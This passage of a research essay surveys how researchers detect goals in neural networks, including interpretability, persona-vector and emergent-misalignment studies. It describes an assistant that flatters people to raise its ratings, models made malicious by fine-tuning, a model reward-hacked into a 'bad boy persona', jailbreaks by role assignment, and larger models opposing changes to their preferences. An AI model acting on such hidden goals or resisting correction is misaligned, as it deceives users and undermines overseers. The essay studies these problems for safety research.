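The theorem is general because it concerns only an agent's choices, but for the same reason it predicts little about the agent's internal structure. It would also apply to a table that lists an action for every situation and goal. The information must be somewhere in a capable network's activations, since these determine its choices, but there may be no component that looks like a model, and the agent may not use one to plan. Shai and colleagues made a much riskier prediction, that a particular shape would appear in particular activations.

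People have overread such results before. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which many people took to show that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible always does the same thing in the same state. A controller that does the same thing in every state would meet this condition.

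The investigator also can't use the theorem to find out whether the office assistant accepts a task and quietly works towards something else, because the competence condition assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal it receives. A researcher relies on that assumption when extracting a world model by giving the agent a goal and watching what it does.

### A workspace like the brain's

Theories from other fields can also suggest what to look for. The psychologist Bernard Baars first proposed global workspace theory, which concerns the difference between what people are aware of and what their brains do automatically. On this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, and people become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. People can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

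In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported something similar in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each token in a model's vocabulary, it measures how much a small change in the activations at some layer raises the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later, and averages this over 1,000 passages. For example, if a change of 0.1 in some direction raises the score for "lemon" by 0.3 in one passage and 0.1 in another, the average effect is 2 per unit of change. Averaging separates what a model is generally ready to talk about from what it happens to say in one passage.

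The method gives one direction for each token. Only about 25 are meaningfully active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, but they seem to matter a great deal for some tasks. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

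In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in fluent Spanish. This matches the theory's division between deliberate and automatic processing.

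It matters for the dispute whether the neuroscience guided the search or the researchers fitted it to their results afterwards. The paper's introduction lists five properties of consciously accessible information. Gurnee and colleagues say they searched for representations with the first property, which is that the model can put them into words, and "then discovered that, rather surprisingly, they satisfy the others". The researchers therefore took their search criterion and a list of further things to test from the theory. They could not tell from the theory which directions would meet the criterion, and they did not confidently expect those directions to have the other properties. The tests for those properties could still have failed, for example if the swap had also changed the language of the continuation.

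The theorists later made some predictions themselves. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, exchanged comments with the team while it was revising the paper, as they describe in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In people, linking two events across a gap in time seems to require awareness, while linking events that overlap does not. Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing for an equivalent, and the team gave the model sequences in which the first word determined the last. Suppressing the workspace directions made the model worse at completing the sequence when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. The results are preliminary, but the prediction came from the theory before the experiment was run, and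 the experiment could have contradicted it.

Other parts of the theory fit less well. People can hold about three or four things in working memory, not 25. Dehaene and Naccache suggested that several tokens might describe one idea, and a later analysis found about six ideas in all, usually one or two per layer. Their explanation may be right, but it is weaker evidence than a number predicted in advance. The brain's workspace also depends on signals that circulate between regions, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study AI consciousness accept that the model has a privileged set of representations, but are less sure that these form a single connected system. They also note that the paper does not show the separate processors that, in the theory, a workspace connects.

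Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who repeated the main findings on another company's model, reached a similar expectation without using neuroscience. A model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to store 7 somewhere. If many of its circuits need the same intermediate results, storing them in a standard form is efficient. In his commentary, he says that the workspace hypothesis seemed to make useful predictions, but warns against reading too much into after-the-fact analysis. His argument somewhat weakens the evidence for the neuroscience theory, since a much simpler theory predicts much of the same result.

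The theory distinguishes deliberate from automatic processing, and a goal might involve either. Searching the workspace would be most useful if the office assistant deliberated about its ratings, because the lens might then show words such as "rating" or "approval" while the assistant wrote a polite answer. But if training had made flattery automatic, the assistant might flatter people the same way it continues a Spanish passage, without using the workspace. A search of the workspace could then find nothing, even though the model reliably puts ratings first.

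### Letting theory grow out of experiments

Simon and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They think the study of deep learning has changed from a mathematical field concerned with what networks could do into a science that has to explain what they are observed to do. They want a theory, which they call *learning mechanics*, that follows from the basic equations of training and makes numerical predictions that experiments can check. They think much of the work will start from regularities that experimenters find, so they do not expect theorists to produce it alone.

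They give five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. Other networks become simpler in a limit, such as infinite width, much as a gas becomes simpler when physicists treat it as having infinitely many molecules. Simple laws describe some overall quantities, such as how performance improves with scale. Researchers can separate the effects of many training settings from the rest of the process. Some behaviour recurs across very different networks and tasks.

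The *edge of stability*, one of the regularities on their list, shows how theory and experiment can depend on each other. Each training step moves the weights downhill on the loss. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature k, a step of size s changes the distance x from the bottom to (1 − sk)x. If s is 0.1 and k is 25, a distance of 1 becomes −1.5 and then 2.25, so the weights overshoot further each time. This happens whenever k is greater than 2/s, which is 20 here, so elementary theory suggests that training should break down beyond that point. But when experimenters trained networks on all the data at every step, the curvature often rose to about 2/s and hovered there while the loss continued to fall over time.

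Without the formula, nobody would have noticed that the curvature stopped at a special value, but theorists using the formula alone would have expected training to fail. Simon and colleagues compare such regularities with the laws of Kepler, who worked out the shape of the planets' orbits from observations decades before Newton explained them. On this view, observers can start without a finished theory, but their observations aren't yet an explanation. The global workspace paper is perhaps at Kepler's stage. It describes a pattern that Nanda has found again in another company's model, but nobody has yet explained in detail how information enters the workspace.

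Simon and colleagues would rather predict typical behaviour accurately than prove limits on the worst case, and they expect their theory to fail in some small or specially constructed networks, whereas Wentworth's nail-factory test is about the worst case. An accurate theory of average behaviour could greatly improve training and still fail to detect an assistant that behaves badly in only a few situations.

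The physics-minded approach to finding goals would start with a measurement. Researchers might train many networks to earn high ratings and many others to do sound work, then look for a quantity that reliably separates the two groups. If they found one, theorists would have something definite to explain. The researchers would have to decide what to measure, but they would not first have to agree on what a goal is.

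## Definitions of a goal and what each says to measure

Researchers can start measuring networks before they agree on what a goal is, but what they choose to measure will reflect some idea of one. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several definitions precise enough to use, and two investigators using different definitions may disagree about whether the same network has a goal.

A toy robot makes the differences easier to see. It stands at a fork in a corridor, with a charger to the left and a parcel to the right. Over many trials, it goes left nine times in ten. It can also answer questions in English.

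### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in treating a system as having goals when this helps them predict what it does. He called this approach the *intentional stance*. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but people who assume it is trying to win can predict that it will beat them, even if they don't know how it works.

On this view, an investigator can identify a system's goal without examining its internals. She lists possible goals, works out what a competent system with each goal would do, and keeps the goal that best predicts the system's behavior. "Reach the charger" predicts the robot's choice nine times in ten, but so does "go left". To tell which goal fits better, she can swap the charger and the parcel and watch the robot again.

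Swapping objects in a system's environment does not always reveal its goal, because a goal can be more or less specific. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what a mouse wants when it heads for a piece of cheese. It might want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a chosen model fits the system.

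Their examples show that several goals can fit the same behaviour equally well, but a new experiment, such as offering the mouse a yellow sponge, may distinguish them. Choosing the right experiment is harder. For the office assistant, it would have to be a task in which a worse answer earns a higher rating.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. It measures how much better an observer could predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The goal is a utility function U, as in decision theory.

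A goal alone predicts little, because a system may pursue it well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore compare the real system with a family of imaginary agents that all pursue U with different degrees of success. Each agent behaves as randomly as it can while still achieving its own average utility, so that the comparison assumes nothing else about it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a single decision, the imaginary agents choose option d in situation s with probability

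π_β(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

U(d, s) is the expected utility of the option, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β sets how reliably the agent gets what it wants. At β = 0 it chooses at random, at a large positive β it nearly always takes the best option, and at a large negative β it nearly always takes the worst. The score of a real system π with n options is

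MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where E is the average over the choices that the real system makes. If the system makes several decisions in a row, the terms for each decision add up.

Suppose an investigator scores the robot for the goal "left", with a utility of 1 for going left and −1 for going right. The imaginary agent that predicts it best also goes left with probability 0.9, which requires β = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The average logarithm of the probability that this agent gives to the robot's actual choice is

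0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.095 − 0.230 = −0.325

Random guessing gives ln(1/2) ≈ −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A robot that always went left would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that tossed a coin would score 0. Doubling every utility would not change the score, because the best β would halve.

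A robot that went left only one time in ten would also score 0.37 for the goal "left", with β = −ln 3. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a system's behavior is an accident, and a system that always avoids something is not doing so by accident. They suggest that anyone who dislikes this could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

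They also tested the measure on a small grid where an agent must reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the area from one square to four, the score of the best possible agent fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When they instead searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal made up of only those squares predicted its path better than the real one. As in the mouse example, an investigator who trusted the best fit would have concluded that the agent had a narrower goal than it did.

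The measure has similar trouble telling means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. This helps an investigator who can't wait a week, but a high score doesn't show whether the system cares about tomorrow or next week.

The score depends on what the investigator records. If she counts the system's own actions as the outcome, every system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model for the text it writes would therefore reveal little. If she leaves out what the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. For the office assistant, she would have to suspect already that it was pursuing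 ratings, and record them. The calculation also requires her to try out other ways the system could behave in the same environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

### An internal search with an objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an *optimizer* by its internal workings rather than its behaviour. A system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search through options as its designer did.

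Training is also a search, for weights that do well on a score the developers chose. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it might produce a network that runs its own search, with an objective that merely correlated with the developers' score during training. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective might be to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behavior in those mazes won't show which. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the two objectives would lead it to different places.

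Under this definition, an investigator should look inside the network for candidate plans, a score for each, and a step that picks the plan with the highest score. If she finds them, she can read the objective before anyone builds the maze with blue doors. This is a large advantage over watching behaviour, especially if the system might behave well only during tests.

John Wentworth would go further and change the objective, using a method he calls "Retarget the Search" in *The Plan − 2023 Version*. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* sets out the same steps. Researchers find the network's internal concept for something they want it to aim at, such as what the user intends, then find the search process and rewire it to aim at that concept. Wentworth's baseline is an existing technique that edits facts in a language model by adding a small adjustment to its weights. He expects it to fail because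 it relies on badly chosen units. He also thinks researchers would need a mathematical description of the human concept to check that the network's concept matches it. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* raises the further concern that the network may represent such a concept only fuzzily.

A search may also depend on its goal in more than one place. Suppose a route planner ranks unfinished routes by the distance covered so far plus a stored estimate of the distance left to the station, and explores the route with the lowest total first. Someone changes the destination to the hospital but doesn't update the estimates. A route that has gone 2 km towards the hospital and is now 9 km from the station gets a total of 11, while a route that has gone 2 km towards the station and is 1 km from it gets 3. The planner will explore the second route first, and if its time is limited, it may never reach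 the hospital. A large network could have thousands of such shortcuts, learned for the old objective and stored far from where the objective itself is stored.

The definition may also leave out systems that people would want to include. Hubinger and colleagues write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue something coherently. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work on mice in which brain cells tracked how far the animal had got through a task, and conclude that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it. An investigator who looked only for a search and an objective would miss an AI office assistant that raises its ratings through many learned habits.

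Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read a task from a network's weights. They trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly. That conclusion seems too strong because the classifier saw only raw weights. Hubinger and colleagues would also say that a network that sorts points into two groups generally has no objective to find.

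### A utility function fitted to answers

Another approach is to ask models which outcomes they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and had them choose one by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each one.

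They then looked for a utility function that would produce those answers. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies randomly from one question to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the system prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its average. Suppose that every outcome has a variance of ½ and that the robot chooses "the parcel arrives" over "I am fully charged" 84% of the time. Since Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, the parcel's average utility is 1 higher. If it also chooses being charged over standing idle 84% of the time, the parcel is 2 above standing idle, and the robot should choose it 98% of the time. If it doesn't, no utility function of this kind fits its answers well.

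The fit improved as the models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A system that answered at random but stuck to its answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. When the largest models could reply freely to questions such as which painting to save from a fire, they gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) has since applied the same method to models' preferences about education.

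There is good evidence that the answers are consistent, but a model that has read what millions of people wrote could be consistently reporting what people tend to prefer. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suggest that overlapping training data makes the utilities of large models similar. They also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as particular American politicians, and fitted utilities to those answers by the same method. The method evidently works on a character that a model is playing, so a good fit doesn't show that the preferences belong to the model.

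The forced choice also does not distinguish a model with no preference from one that always replies "A", since asking the question in both orders would give each outcome 50% in either case. Even the free replies are only statements, so a model's choice of a painting in conversation is weak evidence about what it would do with tools and a task.

The result that attracted the most alarm, an exchange rate between lives, rests on more assumptions. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve of the form U = a ln N + b, where N is the number of people. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between the two values of b produces a ratio of ten, because e^2.3 ≈ 10. An error of 0.7 in that gap would double or halve the ratio. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny valuing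 one country's people above another's when asked directly. They treat the pattern across many choices as the real preference, but the denial is also a stated preference, and the definition gives no reason to discount it.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes that predicted an outcome's utility from a model's activations, and in larger models the probes did nearly as well as the fitted function. A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information to decide what to do.

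### Tests on language models

All of these methods can confuse what a system wants with what it is able to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

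In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement was off by about 10%. To gauge the model's ability, the researchers asked it only to estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall a tower it could build with errors of the size it made. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model could build a 17 cm tower but built only a 16.5 cm one, its score would be (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

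Every model took fewer measurements when finding the heights was part of a larger job. No model used its abilities fully on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models ranked similarly across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

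Everitt and colleagues measure only how hard a model works towards the goal in its instructions. They point out that companies may also train models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which could lead a model to measure too few blocks. A low score for the office assistant might therefore mean that it has another goal, but would not show which one.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined a behavioural test with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, find its way to a goal square on a grid. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They guess that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.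 Under the intentional stance, an investigator would have some reason to add "collect keys" to the model's goals, though the instructions gave it no reason to want a key.

They then trained a probe to reconstruct, from the model's activations, what the model took to be in each square. The probe was right about 70% of the time. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate map. Some of this agreement is probably due to chance, since there are only four possible moves. In most conditions, the real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one did. When the researchers edited activations to represent the agent or the goal in a different place, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once. The study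 shows that examining a model's activations can change how we interpret its failures, but it hasn't yet established that the map drives the behaviour.

### One robot, several answers

Suppose the investigator now looks inside the robot at the fork and finds a single rule: go left with probability 0.9, whatever lies at either end. When she asks the robot which it prefers, it chooses the parcel over the charger 84% of the time.

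| Method | What she measures | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | How well each possible goal predicts the robot's moves | "Go left" or "reach the charger"; only "go left" after a swap |
| MEG | Improvement on random guessing, for a chosen goal | 0.37 for "left"; for "charger", 0.37 at first and 0 once the ends swap at random |
| Internal search | Options, an objective and a comparison | No goal |
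| Fitted utility | Choices between described outcomes | The parcel, by 1 unit |
| Use of abilities | Results on an assigned task | −0.8 when told to fetch the parcel |

The score for "charger" falls to 0 because the robot then reaches the charger half the time, as it would by choosing at random. Only the corridor has changed. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limitation, and suggest that changing a system's surroundings might separate true goals from ones that merely fit. The score of −0.8 assumes that the robot could fetch the parcel every time if it used its abilities. It succeeds one time in ten and a robot choosing at random succeeds five times in ten, so the score is (0.1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5).

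A second robot could behave identically at the original fork but work differently. It looks at both ends, scores the charger higher than the parcel, and adds random noise before choosing. Hubinger and colleagues would say that this robot has an objective and the first has none. The behavioural methods can't distinguish the two until someone swaps the ends, when the second robot turns right and the first keeps going left.

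Better experiments therefore resolve some of the disagreement, but more swapping will not reconcile what the robot says with what it does. Someone who wants to know where it will be in an hour should ignore its answers, while someone studying how it describes itself might care only about them.

### Whether these definitions are enough to start with

The essay *We are confused about agency* supports starting with existing definitions. In the discussion below it, its author argues that AI safety needs clarity about a specific agent more than about agency in general. For example, an investigator who knows which question she is asking about the robot can choose a method and get a useful answer. The author also doubts that a general theory of agency could ever be finished, because agents invent theories themselves and the general theory would have to keep absorbing them.

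The critics reply that these definitions assume that a system's concepts don't change. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. Suppose a machine built then had the goal of keeping phlogiston out of the air. When it learned about oxygen, it might decide to prevent fires, or to protect the oxygen, or that its work was done because phlogiston doesn't exist. An investigator who had measured its goal beforehand by any of these methods could not predict which.

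Each method fails here. The intentional stance gives good predictions only until the discovery. The MEG calculation needs a variable for the amount of phlogiston, and no such quantity exists. The internal search might still aim at the same feature in the network, but that feature would now mean something else. The machine could still answer questions about phlogiston, and a utility function might fit its answers perfectly. None of the definitions identifies the parts of a mind that survive when it changes itself. One commenter on the essay suggests that a theory should focus on those parts, because anything that tends to disappear is probably not central.

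The objection is weaker for a language model whose weights stay fixed after training, because its concepts change mainly when the company releases a new version, and an investigator can then measure again. It is stronger for a system that keeps learning while it works. Mazeika and colleagues asked models a related question, about futures in which their own preferences had reversed, and larger models were more opposed to changes in the preferences they held most strongly. Those answers don't show whether the models' preferences would survive such a change.

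Researchers could test the critics' claim by measuring a model's goals with several methods, training it further on material that changes how it understands the subject of those goals, and measuring again. If one method still predicted the model's behavior after the change, the case for starting with existing definitions would be much stronger. If none did, the critics would have better evidence than the historical example of phlogiston.

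## Goal-related structure found without a definition of goals

Some researchers have looked for the causes of a network's behavior without first defining a goal. They started with something odd the network did and looked inside the network for the cause. In several cases they found a part they could edit to change where an agent went or how a chatbot treated people. The two camps disagree about how much such a part reveals about the system's goals.

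### An agent that looks for cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in new mazes, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71% of them, and the choice depended partly on how close the cheese was in a straight line, even when the walls made the route long.

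A middle layer of the network contains 128 grids of activations. The researchers picked out by eye 11 grids whose high values were at the cheese's position. They replaced the values in these grids with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues scored the edits by the typical probability of each step on the direct route to a chosen square. This averaged 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-step probabilities, not success rates. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.695 would finish a ten-step route without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time. Moving the cheese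 worked better than any edit, so the researchers had not found everything in the network that tracks it.

The edits may not have changed what the agent wants. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations while the agent ran. The agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, often as if it could not see any, whereas adding the difference had no effect. An agent that still wants cheese but is wrong about where it is would behave similarly. In decision-theoretic terms, the grids may be part of the agent's beliefs (P) rather than its values (U).

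### Bad advice and bad characters

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a small set of examples that answered programming requests with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect. They scored each model on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or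 control people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

"Gives bad advice about cars" accurately describes the training, but nobody would predict the bank robbery from it. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a better description in the activations, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries, trained on the kind of text that GPT-4o had learned from before it became a chatbot. They ran both models on the 44 questions and calculated how much the average strength of each entry rose from the original to the fine-tuned model.

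They kept the 1,000 entries that had risen most and tested them by *steering*, adding a multiple of an entry's direction to the activations while the model runs. Ten entries made the original model misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned models behave better when subtracted, with no more than 10% of the answers becoming incoherent. They read the passages that activated each entry only after choosing these ten.

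The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona to ordinary GPT-4o made it answer like a comical villain. The rise in this entry alone also separated every misaligned model in their comparison from every aligned one.

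Their explanation is that a model learns to write as many different characters while it learns to predict text. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice is an easy way to do well on a set of bad advice, and this strengthens the character's other habits too. A further experiment, in which the team rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for wrong answers, fits this explanation. The reward was a single number with no instructions to be malicious, but the model became misaligned too, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona".

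The entry could also serve as an early warning, because it became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared when the share was somewhere between 25% and 75%. A version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests also scored 0%, but it was more deceptive on other tests, and the toxic persona was more active in it. Training on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% in the model trained on insecure code.

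Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward case. They already knew about the bad behaviour, another model could recognise it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. When they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning examples, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona and three sarcastic entries were still among the top 100. An investigator who did not know what was wrong would therefore have had a short list to read, but would still have needed a test for bad behaviour to find out which entries mattered.

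### How general the finding is

Researchers disagree about whether all misaligned models share one cause. Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models trained on different kinds of bad data, and the directions were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tests other kinds of data. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment, but removing a direction extracted from a copy trained on insecure code increased it. An investigator who relied on a direction from a different model could therefore make the model they were studying more misaligned.

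A direction extracted from a model that is already misaligned may only describe an effect of the misalignment, not its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a small group of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, then testing them against random groups of the same size. This is a better design because the directions cannot be a by-product of the fine-tuning.

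*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart more than it leads the model to adopt a villain's role.

### Persona vectors

Wang and colleagues had to search millions of entries because they did not know what they were looking for. A researcher who can name a trait has a cheaper method. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, among them Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, introduced it in 2025 under the name *persona vectors*. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training chatbots, it needs nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. An automatic procedure uses the description to collect two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that does not. The vector is the average activation over the first group minus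 the average over the second:

**v** = mean(**a**, with the trait) − mean(**a**, without it)

If a layer has two neurons, and their average activations are (4, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 1) for plain ones, the vector **v** for flattery is the difference, (3, 0). To steer the model, a researcher replaces the activations **a** with **a** + α**v**, which strengthens the trait if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative. She can also monitor the trait during a conversation or a training run by measuring how far the activations point along **v**, without changing them.

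*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) indicates the size of the effects, though each figure comes from a single run. Fine-tuning on examples of a trait, such as sycophancy or making up facts, raised its expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. Steering the original models away from the trait while they ran usually brought it below 6% and preserved at least 89% of their coherence. The exception was a Llama model steered away from making things up, whose coherence fell to 40%. A second method adds the vector during fine-tuning, so that training is less likely to build the trait into the weights. It kept the models coherent but only partly suppressed the trait.

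*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) finds that steering with vectors for standard personality traits reliably shifts a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but that an explicit instruction about personality in the prompt consistently overrides the steering. This suggests that the vectors do not represent a fixed character, since a sentence in the prompt should not override one so easily.

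The investigator of the office assistant could use a sycophancy vector to see whether flattery rose from one version to the next. But she could not tell from the vector whether the assistant flatters people to earn high ratings or out of habit, because the flattering replies used to compute it would include both kinds.

### An axis for the assistant

A chatbot normally plays a helpful assistant, one of many characters it could play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked where this character lies among the others. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and trickster. In each role, each model answered the same 240 questions under five different instructions, for a total of 1,200 replies. The researchers then averaged the model's activations over the replies that fitted the role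 to get a vector for that role.

The researchers then looked for the directions along which these vectors vary most. The main one ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 between any two. Fantastical characters were at one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The models' ordinary replies lay almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the *assistant axis* as the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average over all the roles.

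Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt other identities. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally said it was a language model, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma often wrote in mystical, theatrical prose. The axis also existed in some form before the models were trained as assistants. When Lu and colleagues steered these earlier versions of two models toward the assistant, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in religious terms.

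The models also moved along the axis without any steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, and drifted away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model about its own consciousness. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. Drift was moderately correlated with harmful answers to a later question (r between 0.39 and 0.52). But distance from the assistant does not measure malice, since the demon persona is about as far from it as the angel persona and gives more harmful answers.

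Lu and colleagues limited the drift with a method called *activation capping*. Let **v** be the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest position they allow on it:

**a** ← **a** − **v** × min(**a** · **v** − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. If a reply's position **a** · **v** is 2, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3**v** and moves the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and the rule changes nothing. The researchers set τ at about the position of a typical assistant reply and applied the rule at several neighbouring layers.

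They tested capping on Qwen and Llama with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's safety training, here by assigning it a harmful role. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. That is a large effect for a single direction, but a model that gave harmful answers to 80% of the prompts would still do so for about 32%.

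The three models were not among the most capable of their time, and other models simulated the users. Lu and colleagues also think a single linear direction is probably too simple a description of the assistant.

### Emotion concepts

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model represents emotion concepts and how those representations affect its behaviour. Whether or not the model feels anything, a representation of fear could change its choices, as a persona feature does, because the model has learned how frightened people write and act.

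In the commentary *how emotions affect llms*, Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, compares the method to psychiatry and suggests that monitoring and intervention could be useful for language models. The lab doubts that the results necessarily teach us about emotion in brains. It is more interested in the gap between inspecting every component and understanding the whole, which Jonas and Kording had encountered with their chip.

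An emotion is even less like a utility function than a character is, because it does not specify an outcome to pursue. But it may change which outcomes a system pursues and how far it will go to reach them. An investigator who measured an assistant's goals only in calm conversations could miss these changes.

### Whether a character is a goal

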